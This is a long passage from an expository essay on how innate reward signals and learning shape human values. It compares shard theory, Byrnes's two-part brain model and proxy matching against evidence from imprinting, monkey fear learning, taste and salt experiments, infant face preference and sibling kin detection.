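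Under this rule, the dog's value fades if the rewards stop. Suppose that on the fourth visit the spaniel is asleep and the toddler gets no contact. The error is 0 − 0.875, so the dog's value drops to about 0.44. Each further visit without contact halves it again, and after five more it is close to zero. But people go on loving dogs that have grown too old to play. Either other rewards keep the value up, or learning slows down or stops, or love for a dog is more than an estimate of future reward.

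The formula also assumes that the learner divides the world into situations. A real visit contains a dog, a kitchen, a neighbour and a smell of toast, and the brain has to decide which of them to credit. One simple scheme gives each familiar feature its own value, sums the values of the features present, and then adds αδ to each of those values.

Suppose the toddler first meets the dog in the neighbour's kitchen. The error is 1, so "dog" and "kitchen" both rise to 0.5. Next she visits the kitchen while the dog is out, expects 0.5 and gets nothing, so "kitchen" falls to 0.25. Then she meets the dog in a park, where she again gets 1 after expecting 0.5, and "dog" rises to 0.75. After three experiences, the values of "dog" and "kitchen" have started to diverge. If she had only ever met the dog in that kitchen, they would have stayed equal. If she had no concept of a dog yet, the credit would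 have gone to whatever concept she did have, such as "big brown moving thing".

### Shard theory

Pope and Turner call each context-triggered tendency a shard. The toddler might have one shard triggered by the jingle, another by the dog's whimpering, and a third by loneliness. Several can be active at once and steer her toward different plans. In the theory's standard example, drinking juice has built up a shard that steers a child toward plans the child expects to end in juice.

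Something similar happens in the lamprey, a jawless fish. Separate regions of its forebrain each promote one behaviour, such as fleeing or fastening onto a rock, and promote it more strongly when conditions suit it. The striatum holds all these behaviours back and releases only the most strongly promoted one. This makes competition between tendencies a reasonable picture of how brains choose, but it doesn't show that reinforcement created the tendencies that compete in people.

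Shard theory implies that some things are easier to value than others, because credit for a reward can only go to a concept that the learner already has and is using when the reward comes. Nearly all children form concepts of people, animals and home early, so these concepts receive credit for years. Few adults ever learn the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so it receives almost no credit.

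Early values also shape later experience. A child who likes dogs seeks them out and gets more reinforcement as a result, so a small difference at age two could grow into a large one by age ten. This offers one answer to the problem of the sleeping spaniel. An older child who loves the dog still sits next to it, and the comfort or parental approval the child finds there keeps the attachment going after the play has stopped.

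Pope allows for influences on learning other than reward. On AXRP he said that infants probably have a bias towards looking at face-like shapes, which affects what they learn about but isn't itself a reward. He also said that the layout of the brain and the amount of noise in its neurons probably make some things easier to learn than others. These additions are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, because genes could produce almost any observed value through each of them. A sympathetic reader asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether neurons ever move from one shard to another. The theory can't give exact predictions without answers to questions like these.

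### Byrnes's two-part brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, divides the brain into two parts. The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the striatum. Its output is useless at first and gradually improves with experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, runs on rules that genes specify and sends the learning part rewards and other training signals.

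In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes argues that each part needs its own way of processing sensory input. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a diving bird. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects this pattern and connects directly to a circuit that makes them run. The visual cortex may learn the same pattern, but genes can't connect what it learns to the escape circuit, for the reason Turner gave in the case of death.

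Byrnes also proposes how learned concepts come to influence innate circuits anyway. He thinks the brain contains many small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a single signal from the steering part, such as "about to flinch" or "about to cry", based on whatever is active in the learning part. Many neurons feed into it at first. Connections that help it predict the signal survive, and the rest weaken.

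Genes only have to fix where the predictor's output goes. Learning finds the neurons that are useful as input, so genes don't have to locate the neurons for "dog". According to Asterisk, laughter may develop this way. A baby laughs when it detects a little danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A predictor learns which situations set off that response. As the child's concepts become more abstract, so do the situations, until an adult laughs at an awkward remark.

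A rat experiment that Pope described on AXRP suggests that brains keep separate predictions of this sort. Experimenters squirted very salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the source. A drug then produced the bodily effects of severe salt deprivation. The rats immediately went to the source, even though all their experiences of it had been bad.

The temporal-difference rule with a single value can't produce this, because each squirt should have lowered the source's value. If instead the rat's brain stores the prediction "this gives salt" with strength 1, and an innate circuit multiplies it by −1 normally and by +1 during salt shortage, the source's value flips from −1 to +1 with no new learning. Pope accepts Byrnes's explanation of the result, so shard theory and Byrnes differ less here than their different vocabularies make it seem.

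The anatomical evidence for the two-part model is indirect. A 2023 paper in *Nature*, cited in Asterisk, found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly where Byrnes puts the steering part. But these regions also control breathing and body temperature, which could account for some of the variety. The evidence from fruit flies fits the model more closely. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre, as expected if a brain trained many predictors separately. According to Asterisk, Byrnes's hypotheses about where the predictors are in the brain, and how they support particular social instincts, are not yet fully worked out.

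*Social agency*, a 2026 essay, objects to how Byrnes explains planning. In one of his examples, a person plans to order prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, by using a learned model of the world to foresee eating it. The essay proposes instead that the person has learned from other people to associate hunger with ordering food, and simply follows that association. Some human values could form in the same way. A child may say that dogs are wonderful because everyone at home says so, before any dog has rewarded her. The two-part model can explain this if other people's approval counts as an innate reward, but then much of the explanation lies in what the family happens to approve of.

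### Proxy matching and imprinting

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning, argued in reply to Turner's essay that evolution had solved information inaccessibility many times, through what he calls proxy matching. Genes specify a simple detector, the proxy, which responds to roughly the right thing during a limited period of development. Whichever learned circuit is active at the same times as the proxy becomes attached to the innate response and gradually takes over from the proxy. The proxy can be very crude because it only has to distinguish the target from the other things the young animal is likely to meet.

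*From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, a 2012 paper by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that Asterisk describes, presents a computer model of a similar idea. The model starts with a detector for one object making another move. Hands are often the cause, so the model can use the detector to label them and learn what they look like. It then learns to judge where someone is looking, using an innate face detector and the assumption that people tend to look at their hands. The model shows that a simple motion cue can lead to this more complex skill, but not that infants learn it this way.

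Cannell's main biological example is filial imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird learns to follow a particular object, normally its mother. Byrnes explains it similarly in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. A simple image processor in the bird's brain detects things that look vaguely like a mother. For a few hours after hatching, each detection trains a predictor to respond to whatever the bird is seeing. Then the training stops for good. The predictor's output rewards the bird for staying near the object and for planning to get near it. Because the detector is undiscriminating, goslings without their mother will imprint on other animals, boots or boxes.

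Byrnes says he hasn't read the imprinting literature deeply, and the experiments complicate his sketch. He puts the critical period at 13 to 16 hours after hatching, a figure that goes back to Eckhard Hess. In the 1950s, Hess put mallard ducklings on a circular runway with a moving decoy and found that those exposed to it at that age imprinted most strongly.

In 1985 Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn reported a study of chicks that had spent their first day in darkness. They showed some chicks a rotating red box for 100 minutes and others a rotating stuffed hen, then let them choose between the two. Two hours after the training, the chicks preferred the object they had seen. A day after it, preferences had shifted towards the hen, including among chicks trained on the box.

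So chicks seem to have an innate preference that appears later than the learned one and can favor a different object. It is also crude. When Johnson and Horn cut up a stuffed hen and jumbled the parts, chicks approached it as readily as an intact one, provided the head and neck were in order. They didn't prefer the hen to a stuffed duck, or even to a stuffed polecat, which eats chickens. Horn and Brian McCabe had also found that damage to a small area of the forebrain greatly weakened the preference for the box in chicks trained on the box, but had much less effect on the preference for the hen in chicks trained on the hen. The learned and innate preferences therefore depend on partly separate brain mechanisms.

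The critical period is also less final than Byrnes's sketch suggests. In 1967, Salzen and Meyer reported that chicks that had spent their first days with one object switched their preference after several days with a different one. This fits a learning rate that falls with age better than one that drops to zero at a fixed age.

Imprinting still supports the basic idea that the three accounts share. A chick's innate preference is too crude to distinguish a hen from a polecat, but it helps the chick end up following its own mother, because the nearest large moving thing with a head on an ordinary farm is nearly always her. The result is reliable in that environment, but an experimenter can change it by keeping the chick in a dark incubator and then showing it a red box. This requires complete control over the first day of the chick's life, which parents can't have over a child's.

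It is unclear how far imprinting bears on human values. Byrnes told a commenter that bonds within human families might have nothing in common with it. Turner objected that imprinting relies on things the senses detect directly, so it avoids the problem of finding an abstract concept. He asked what the proxy could be for "someone is cheating me". He had considered candidates, such as a detector for the bodily signs of anger, but found none plausible.

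Cannell proposes that proxies can build on each other. To explain jealousy, he supposes that innate circuits first attach attraction to a particular person, who then holds the lover's attention. Other circuits respond to signs of interest such as smiling, laughter, touch and widened pupils. Together, these circuits can detect a fairly abstract situation, in which those signs appear between the loved person and somebody else. He also looks for errors that a crude proxy would cause. People get angry at objects that can't have wronged them, and close relatives who grew up apart can be attracted to each other, because the innate cue for kinship is childhood familiarity. These errors offer some support for his view, but he chose them after the fact, and a different theory could explain anger at objects just as easily.

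### Snakes and flowers

Experiments on fear in monkeys, unlike those on imprinting, test whether the same signal can attach to any object the experimenter chooses. Rhesus monkeys raised in laboratories usually aren't afraid of snakes. In 1984 Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and colleagues let six of them watch their wild-born parents react in terror to real and toy snakes. Five of the six quickly became intensely afraid, and the fear was no weaker three months later.

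Cook and Mineka then asked whether a monkey could learn to fear a flower in the same way. They edited videotapes of frightened monkeys so that the animals seemed to be reacting to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, artificial flowers or a toy rabbit. In their 1989 study, each group of laboratory-raised monkeys watched one kind of tape for 12 sessions. The monkeys became afraid of the snake and the crocodile, but not of the flowers or the rabbit.

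A second study, from 1990, controlled the comparison more tightly. One group of monkeys watched tapes in which others panicked at snakes and stayed calm around flowers, and another group watched the reverse. The first group came to fear snakes, but the second came to fear neither snakes nor flowers. To test whether flowers were just harder for monkeys to notice on a screen, Cook and Mineka also had monkeys use the videotaped snakes and flowers as signals in a task that earned them food. The monkeys learned about equally fast with both.

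The monkeys weren't afraid of snakes until they saw another monkey's terror, and seeing that terror didn't make them afraid of flowers, so the fear required both the snake and the terrified monkey. In the temporal-difference rule, α has to be much larger when fear is paired with a snake than with a flower. Genes apparently influence which things a signal can attach to, as well as which signals exist.

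One proposed explanation is that the bias is in the visual system. Snake-like shapes attract attention, so they are more often in mind when fear occurs, and ordinary learning then links the two. The food task counts against this if the shapes always attract attention, because the snakes should then have been easier to learn about there too. It doesn't rule out a version in which alarm directs attention towards snake-like shapes.

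The result counts somewhat against any version of shard theory in which reward circuits and general learning produce nearly all values. A general learner that could connect the flower with food would also have connected it with fear. Pope's attention bias could explain the difference, but the bias would have to depend on the learner's emotional state. Byrnes already lists fear of snakes among the reactions that innate sensory processing makes possible, though he would have to say that the snake detector makes fear easier to learn rather than producing it directly. On Cannell's account, the snake detector is a proxy, and the learner attaches fear to it when it sees the other monkey panic.

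It also limits how far anyone can steer what is learned. The experimenters chose flowers as the target and used a signal that worked for snakes, but they failed even after 12 sessions. Someone who had seen only the snake results might have predicted success.

### Changing the inputs

The three accounts agree about ordinary childhoods and differ mainly when something in the process changes. Suppose a drug removed the innate liking for soft, warm contact from a woman who has loved dogs since she was small. If Byrnes is right, dogs should lose part of their appeal at once, because her brain still predicts soft contact but the prediction no longer brings reward. Shard theory suggests that her tendencies toward dogs would persist at first and weaken only as visits to dogs went unrewarded. Under proxy matching with a closed critical period, she should feel the same as before, because the crude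 cue stopped shaping her values decades ago.

The order of experiences can affect what an animal learns to fear. In 1986, Mineka and Cook reported on eight monkeys that watched others behave calmly around snakes before seeing monkeys panic at them. Watching such panic usually teaches monkeys to fear snakes, but the earlier calm examples protected six of the eight, which never acquired the fear.

In Byrnes's sketch of how children learn to trust strangers, by contrast, later good experiences can overcome a bad start. An innate circuit responds to an unfamiliar adult with fear, and a predictor learns to expect fear around that person. If the adult stays, plays and does no harm, the fear fades and the predictor learns to expect comfort. This works only if the child doesn't run away first, a condition that shard theory emphasizes. A toddler knocked over by the first dog she meets may avoid dogs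 from then on and never have the pleasant meetings that would change her mind, while the same fall after fifty happy visits might hardly matter. Cannell puts the most weight on whether an experience comes before or after the critical period closes. This predicts a sharp change with age, which the chicks that switched objects don't clearly show.

Values are hardest to correct when the relevant concept was missing as they formed. If a child is rewarded around dogs but has only a vague concept of "animal", shard theory expects her to value animals in general. When she later learns to tell dogs from cats, she can start to value dogs in particular, though the older, broader attachment may remain. A Thought Assessor that is still learning would shift to "dog" as soon as that concept predicted the innate signal better, so the delay should have little lasting effect. With proxy matching, a concept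 that forms after the critical period comes too late, and the innate response stays attached to whatever was present during that period, as when a chick follows a box. One missing attachment can also prevent another. In Cannell's account of jealousy, later signals of rivalry would have nothing to attach to in a person who never became attached to anyone in particular.

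## Food: strong innate signals, varied diets

Food should be the easiest case for any theory in which innate signals attach value to learned concepts. A spoonful of lentil stew activates receptors on the tongue, relieves hunger and, a little later, releases nutrients in the gut. A child goes through this sequence several times a day from birth. Few other things people value produce so many innate signals, or produce them so regularly.

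### Taste, hunger and digestion

People distinguish five basic tastes, which are sweet, bitter, sour, salty and umami, the savoury taste of broth. According to *Experience-dependent changes in affective valence of taste in male mice*, newborns suck their lips and turn up the corners of their mouths at sweet or umami solutions, and wrinkle their noses and grimace at bitter or sour ones. Salt can attract or repel, depending on its concentration and how much the body needs.

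*Common Sense about Taste* (Yarmolinsky, Zuker and Ryba, 2009) argues that the taste system exists to decide quickly whether to eat something, rather than to appreciate fine differences in flavor. Mammals have only about 10 to 40 kinds of bitter receptor, and each bitter-sensing cell carries most of them. Rodents can therefore detect thousands of bitter compounds but can't tell them apart.

Experiments on mice show how directly genes control these responses. Researchers took a receptor for spiradoline, a synthetic opiate that mice normally can't taste, and added it to the cells that detect sweetness. The mice became strongly attracted to spiradoline. When the researchers put the same receptor in bitter-sensing cells, the mice avoided the drug. Mice with a bitter receptor in their sweet-sensing cells sought out a bitter compound. In each case the receptors appeared only just before the tests,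 so the mice had no time to learn the preference. *Neuroscience of taste* describes a later experiment in which researchers crossed the connections between taste cells and nerve fibres, and the mice preferred bitter solutions to sweet ones. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* adds that some taste cells respond to several tastes, so the wiring may be less separate than these results suggest.

At this level, preferences are forecastable even in the strict sense. Cats have had a broken copy of a sweet-receptor gene since early in their evolution, so a geneticist could predict from the gene alone that cats would ignore sugar water. Editing the genes can also steer these preferences. Mice are normally indifferent to aspartame, but mice with the human version of the gene acquire human tastes in sweet things.

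A child still has to learn to like lentil stew by connecting its look and smell to the innate signals, and digestion helps the child learn this. In 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues studied mice that lacked a protein needed for tasting sweetness. The mice still came to prefer sugar water to plain water, apparently because of the calories. So a food can gain value through its effects after swallowing, even if it has no taste.

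### Blaming the right meal

Learning which food caused an illness is harder, because the illness may begin hours after the meal. By then the animal has seen, heard and done many other things that it could wrongly blame.

In an experiment published in 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested which cues rats link with electric shock and which with illness. Rats drank sweetened water, and their licking set off a light and a noise. The experimenters then shocked some of the rats and made others ill, for instance with X-rays. Afterwards they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. Garcia (1981) recalled that the shocked rats avoided water that came with the light and noise but still drank sweet water, while the sick rats did the opposite. Garcia's group repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and found that rats linked shock with size and illness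 with taste.

*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a retrospective, says that the original experiment lacked important controls, which later research supplied. The original experiment could not rule out, for example, that illness made rats wary of any strong taste, whether or not they had tasted it before falling ill. But its results do rule out the simplest alternative, that one cue was easier to notice. If the rats had hardly noticed the taste, they would not have learned to avoid it after illness either.

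Later experiments showed that rats can learn to avoid a taste even when illness follows four to six hours later. Like the monkeys that learned to fear snakes but not flowers, the rats seem to have an innate bias toward learning some associations more easily than others. This bias is useful for choosing food because it leads the animal to link nausea to something it ate.

### Salt and the state of the body

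The salt experiment that Pope described on AXRP comes from Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. Its details bear on whether a brain stores the value of a food at all.

Twelve rats learned that when a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, they were about to get a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats soon turned away from the salt lever, and some stayed pressed against the far wall.

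After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected two drugs that imitate severe salt shortage, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the salt lever without any salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared and soon began sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. The other two levers were no more attractive than before. Some days later, when the rats' salt levels had recovered, the salt lever partly repelled them again, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

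Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula that adds one term to the temporal-difference estimate:

W(s) = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

W is how strongly the animal currently wants what the cue predicts, and r is the value it learned in training. The term κ depends on the state of the body. When the body is in the same state as during training, κ equals 1 and its logarithm is zero, so W equals r.

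Suppose, with invented numbers, that training left the lever with a value of −2 and that nothing of interest follows the squirt. In the normal state, W is −2. If salt shortage raises κ to 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, W immediately becomes +1. A rat that could only correct a stored value would have to taste the salt again. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a squirt now worth +2, the lever's value would rise from −2 to 0 after one squirt and to 1 after a second. The real rats rushed to the lever before they had received any squirts in the salt-deprived state.

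The formula is incomplete, because if salt shortage raised κ for every cue, the lever that predicted nothing should have become attractive too. The rats must have stored a separate prediction that one particular lever meant salt, as in Byrnes's explanation. Robinson and Berridge call this prediction a sensory memory of saltiness.

The result also shows that an animal's history of reward and punishment isn't always enough to predict its behavior. Someone who knew about every squirt, but not about the innate circuits for salt, would have predicted that the rats would stay away.

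Other experiments show that stored values still matter. The essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, which applies Byrnes's two-part model, compares the result with work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later tested thirsty, with both devices disconnected, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever.

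The essay suggests that the delay explains the difference. In the salt experiment, the squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew. Rats that pressed a lever for sugar water still had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In an earlier study, rats that had learned to press a food lever while hungry kept pressing it out of habit when full, but their reduced appetite meant they rarely opened the flap to get the food.

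Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt nausea only when he was close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. His stored value for watermelon had led him to look for it, and the taste aversion took effect only once he found it. If the same holds more widely, bodily signals most strongly affect choices about food within reach, and someone planning next week's dinner relies more on what past dinners were like.

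### Changing tastes early and late

Babies' innate dislike of bitterness can make them reject vegetables, as *The Development and Public Health Implications of Food Preferences in Children* points out. But babies can get used to a flavour before they eat solid food, because flavours from the mother's diet reach the amniotic fluid and breast milk.

Mennella and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Prenatal and postnatal flavor learning by human infants* by randomly assigning 46 women to three groups. One group drank 300 millilitres of carrot juice four days a week for three weeks late in pregnancy, and drank water while breastfeeding. The second drank water in pregnancy and carrot juice while breastfeeding. The third drank water in both periods. When the babies were nearly six months old, and before they had eaten any carrot, the researchers filmed them eating plain cereal on one day and carrot-flavoured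 cereal on another.

Babies who had been exposed to the flavour, before birth or in milk, made fewer negative faces at the carrot cereal than at the plain one. The babies in the third group showed no such difference. Mothers who had drunk carrot juice in pregnancy also thought their babies enjoyed the carrot cereal more. The exposed babies tended to eat more of it, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

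More exposure doesn't always have a greater effect. In a later trial, *Learning to like vegetables during breastfeeding*, one month of exposure to vegetable flavours through breast milk worked better than three months. *Chemosensory continuity from prenatal to postnatal life in humans*, a review and meta-analysis, found effects of the mother's diet during the first year, though not on every measure.

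It is less clear how long these effects last. Reissland, Einbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Do Human Fetuses Form Long‐Lasting Chemosensory Memories?*, followed children whose mothers had taken capsules of powdered carrot or kale in the last weeks of pregnancy. At about age three, the children made fewer crying faces at the smell they had been exposed to before birth than at the other one. Only 12 of the original 34 children took part, and they averaged less than one such expression per test, so a few grimaces could have changed the result. An older study found that children of eight or nine whose mothers had eaten garlic in pregnancy preferred garlic-flavoured potato. *Early Eating Behaviours and Food Acceptance Revisited* objects that the study did not account for what the children had eaten since birth. Mothers who ate garlic while pregnant probably kept cooking with it, so their children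 may have learned to like it later.

In adults, the liking for sweetness is hard to shift. *The Sweet Tooth Trial* (Cad, Mars and colleagues, 2025) supplied 180 adults with about half their food for six months. Sweet items made up 7%, 35% or 80% of the food supplied, depending on the group. Diet and urine measures confirmed that the groups ate differently, but their liking for sweetness did not diverge, and afterwards people drifted back to their old intake. Nutrition researcher Marion Nestle notes in her blog post *Industry-funded study of the week* (2026) that the trial had industry funding, which is a good reason to want an independent repeat. The trial also did not test children.

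### Chilli, coffee and taboos

People learn to enjoy some tastes they innately dislike. Coffee is bitter, and many people dislike their first cup. Caffeine may be much of the reason people come to like it, since its effects follow the bitter taste and can act as a reward.

Chilli is harder to explain, because it activates nerve endings that normally respond to painful heat. Around 1980, Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller studied a Mexican village where nearly everyone ate it. Young children disliked chilli and came to like it over several years of meals with people who enjoyed it. The village's dogs and pigs ate chilli in scraps but showed no preference for it. If exposure followed by calories were enough, the animals should have come to like it too. The children probably also learned from the people around them, as *Social agency* proposes for prinsesstårta.

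Culture can also make nutritious food repulsive. Observant Jews and Muslims avoid pork, many Hindus avoid beef, and people in some countries eat dogs, which would horrify people elsewhere. In 2003, Daniel Fessler and Carlos Navarrete compared food taboos in 78 cultures and found that most were about meat, even though people prize it. An outsider could use this pattern to guess that a society's taboo concerns an animal, but not which one.

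Researchers have also tried to predict cuisine from climate. In 1998 Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman counted the spices in traditional recipes from 36 countries and found that hotter countries used more. They suggested that spices protect people from bacteria in food that spoils quickly. But in 2021 Lindell Bromham and colleagues examined more than 33,000 recipes from 70 cuisines and concluded that neither temperature nor the variety of crops or spice plants in each place explained the differences in spice use.

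History also makes diets hard to predict. Chilli plants come from the Americas, and cooks in Thailand and India had none before about 1500. An observer in 1400 with a complete account of human taste receptors and the Thai climate would hardly have predicted that millions of people there would come to find meals dull without chilli, which burns the mouth.

Knowing what the parents eat makes it much easier to predict what a child will eat. But this prediction takes the parents' preferences as given, so it doesn't explain how a cuisine arose.

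People therefore reliably value food, and the visitor with a list of a newborn's innate rewards could have forecast this, along with a liking for sweet things. But she could do little to steer the child away from valuing food or sweetness. A preference for a particular dish may be reliable only within one town. Her list would help her little in forecasting it, but parents can steer it to some extent by what they eat and serve. A bout of sickness can steer it too, though seldom in a way anyone planned. So the food values that are easiest to forecast from innate signals are also the hardest for parents to change.

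### Sweeteners and engineered snacks

The human sweet receptor responds to sugar, saccharin, aspartame and some proteins. For most of human history, intensely sweet food nearly always contained sugar, but manufacturers can now make food sweet without it. This is a distribution shift, meaning that a mind faces situations of a different kind from those it learned in. Here most of the learning happened through evolution, so sweeteners count as new even for a child who has drunk diet cola all her life.

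People who drink diet cola usually know that it contains no sugar, but they like the taste anyway, as one would expect if failed predictions correct beliefs but not goals. Many chose the drink because it has no sugar. They want both the sweetness and to avoid the calories that sweetness once signalled.

Signals from the gut limit how well an artificial sweetener can replace sugar, at least in mice. In 2020 Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues let mice choose between sugar water and an artificially sweetened drink. The mice drank similar amounts of both at first, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar water. Both drinks activate sweet receptors on the tongue, but a nerve pathway from the gut to the brain responded only to the sugar.

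Ice cream and crisps are a different case. The tongue correctly detects their sugar, fat and salt, but these are no longer scarce, so eating as much as possible is no longer a good rule. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a clinic and eat ultra-processed food for two weeks and minimally processed food for another two. The meals were matched for calories, sugar, fat and fibre, and people could eat as much as they liked. On the ultra-processed diet they ate about 500 more calories a day and gained 0.9 kilograms on average. They rated the two diets about equally pleasant, so stronger taste may not be the reason. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, which may have given the signals of fullness less time to work.

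## People: why most humans care about others

Caring about other people is harder to explain than liking food, because the tongue has cells that detect sugar but no receptor detects a mother or a friend. A baby senses warmth, touch, milk, voices and moving shapes, which in most homes come from the same few people. This doesn't settle which of these signals lead the child to value those people, or whether the child comes to value them for themselves or only for the comforts they bring.

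The leading explanation for why infants become attached to their mothers was once that mothers feed them. In 1958 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported on eight infant monkeys that he had taken from their mothers. Each had two dummies, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. For half of the monkeys the wire dummy supplied the milk, but even they spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one, so soft contact seems to have mattered more than food. But soft contact wasn't enough for a normal social life. Monkeys that grew up alone with dummies got on badly with other monkeys, and many of the females later neglected or attacked their first infants.

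### Faces

Newborns also take an interest in faces before they can have learned much about them. McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher (2008), in *The Cognitive and Neural Development of Face Recognition in Humans*, describe a classic experiment on babies with a median age of nine minutes. The babies followed a moving paddle further when it showed a simple face than when the same features were scrambled or upside down.

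One explanation is that babies simply prefer patterns with more in the upper half, as a face has two eyes above one mouth. *Face Processing in Early Development*, a systematic review, cites an experiment in which newborns preferred top-heavy patterns whether or not the patterns looked like faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, doubt that this explanation is complete. Chicks that have never seen a face also prefer face-like patterns, but they have no general preference for top-heavy ones. In the brains of such chicks, the researchers' group found neurons that responded strongly to three dark blobs arranged like eyes and a beak, and much less to the same blobs upside down or out of line.

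The newborn's preference is crude, since three blobs on a paddle are enough to trigger it. According to *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years*, most studies with still pictures find no preference between one and three months of age, and a consistent one again after about three and a half months. John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that an innate mechanism first directs the baby's attention towards faces, and a general learning mechanism then becomes specialised for faces because the baby sees so many of them. This is close to Cannell's proxy matching, except that the innate mechanism directs attention and need not reward anything.

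Two experiments on monkeys tested how much of this interest survives without experience. For one of them, described in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) raised infant Japanese macaques for 6 to 24 months with carers who wore masks. When the monkeys first saw photographs of faces, they preferred them to photographs of objects, and they could tell one human or monkey face from another. They then spent a month with either humans or monkeys whose faces they could see, and afterwards distinguished only faces of that species. McKone and colleagues report that monkeys that had met humans first still couldn't tell monkey faces apart after sharing a cage with ten other monkeys for 11 months.

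In the other experiment, described earlier, rhesus macaques raised by masked carers developed no face areas. *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) also reports where the three animals looked. In 19 pictures with both faces and hands, four normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces, while the three face-deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces matter in their daily lives.

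So Sugita's monkeys seemed to like faces without having seen any, and the others did not. Arcaro and colleagues point out that the preference in Sugita's deprived monkeys was not statistically significant. This weakens his result but doesn't reverse it, because a real preference can miss significance if the animals are few or vary a lot. The two experiments also gave the monkeys different choices. Sugita compared faces with things like cars and houses, which were just as new to the animals. The other experiment compared faces with hands, and people wearing gloves had fed and played with these monkeys since birth. A monkey could prefer faces to cars and still prefer hands to faces.

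Kobylkov and Vallortigara offer another way to reconcile the findings. The innate detector may lie below the cortex and only help the cortical face areas to form, so the absence of those areas would not show that the detector was missing. They add that long deprivation may itself disturb development. Timing can't fully explain the conflicting results, though. Arcaro's group first tested the monkeys' gaze at 90 days, while Sugita's monkeys were at least six months old, so a preference that fades with age should have been weaker in his. The two species may differ, but *Face processing in animal models* cites work on three-week-old rhesus macaques, also raised without faces, that supports an early, rough sensitivity to faces in that species too.

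Carers handled and played with the three monkeys deprived of seeing faces several times a day, and all three later fitted normally into groups of young monkeys. Seeing faces is therefore not essential to a normal social life, as people born blind also show, but it may still help. *Neonatal face-to-face interactions promote later social behaviour in infant rhesus monkeys* describes an experiment that randomly assigned some newborn monkeys to extra sessions in which a human carer looked into their eyes and smacked her lips, as monkey mothers do. At two months, they showed more social interest than monkeys that had received only extra handling.

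Touch, faces and play can apparently substitute for one another to some degree. That would make attachment to people more reliable than a value with one source, because a child who misses one signal still gets the others. It also makes it hard to tell which signal produced the attachment in any particular child.

### Brothers and sisters

Most people care more about their siblings than about other familiar people. Natural selection favors this because siblings share genes, but people cannot sense shared genes directly. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) propose that the brain estimates relatedness from two cues. An older child's brain uses the sight of their own mother caring for a newborn. A younger child was not yet born when the mother nursed the older one, so their brain relies on how many years the two live together under their parents'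 care.

They argue that genes must specify these cues. A child could not learn by trial and error which signs mark a sibling without already knowing who the siblings were.

The researchers tested the idea on more than 600 people, asking how often they helped each sibling, how willing they were to help, and how they felt about incest. Among 185 people with an older sibling, those who had lived with that sibling longer reported more altruism towards them. Among 128 pairs in which the participant was the older sibling, having seen their mother care for the baby correlated with altruism at r = 0.32, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one. Years of living together correlated with altruism at 0.24.

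The two cues usually come together (their correlation was 0.66), so either might only seem to matter because of the other. A partial correlation removes the overlap. With A for altruism, M for seeing the mother's care and C for years together, the formula is

r(A, M without C) = (r_AM − r_AC × r_MC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_MC²)).

Putting in the numbers gives

(0.32 − 0.24 × 0.66) / √((1 − 0.24²)(1 − 0.66²)) ≈ 0.22.

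Swapping M and C gives about 0.04 for years together. Once an older child has seen the mother with the baby, more years together seem to add almost nothing.

These effects are modest. The cue is associated with about 10% of the variation in altruism (0.32 squared). Since 84% of older siblings had seen their mother care for the newborn, the comparison depends on a small group who had not, perhaps 20 of the 128 pairs. The data are also correlational. An older child who watches a mother with a new baby usually also hears that big sisters look after little brothers, and gets praise for fetching nappies. Shard theory could explain the extra altruism through these lessons and praise, without any estimate of kinship. Lieberman and colleagues concede that an unidentified cue closely correlated with the two they measured could be responsible.

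The findings also hold outside the original sample. *Coresidence duration and cues of maternal investment regulate sibling altruism across cultures* reports support for both cues from six studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina, although seeing one's father care for the baby had no effect. However, the difficulty that Turner raised still applies to a kinship estimate, because a child has to learn to recognise "my mother" and "a newborn", and the theory does not explain how an innate circuit identifies them.

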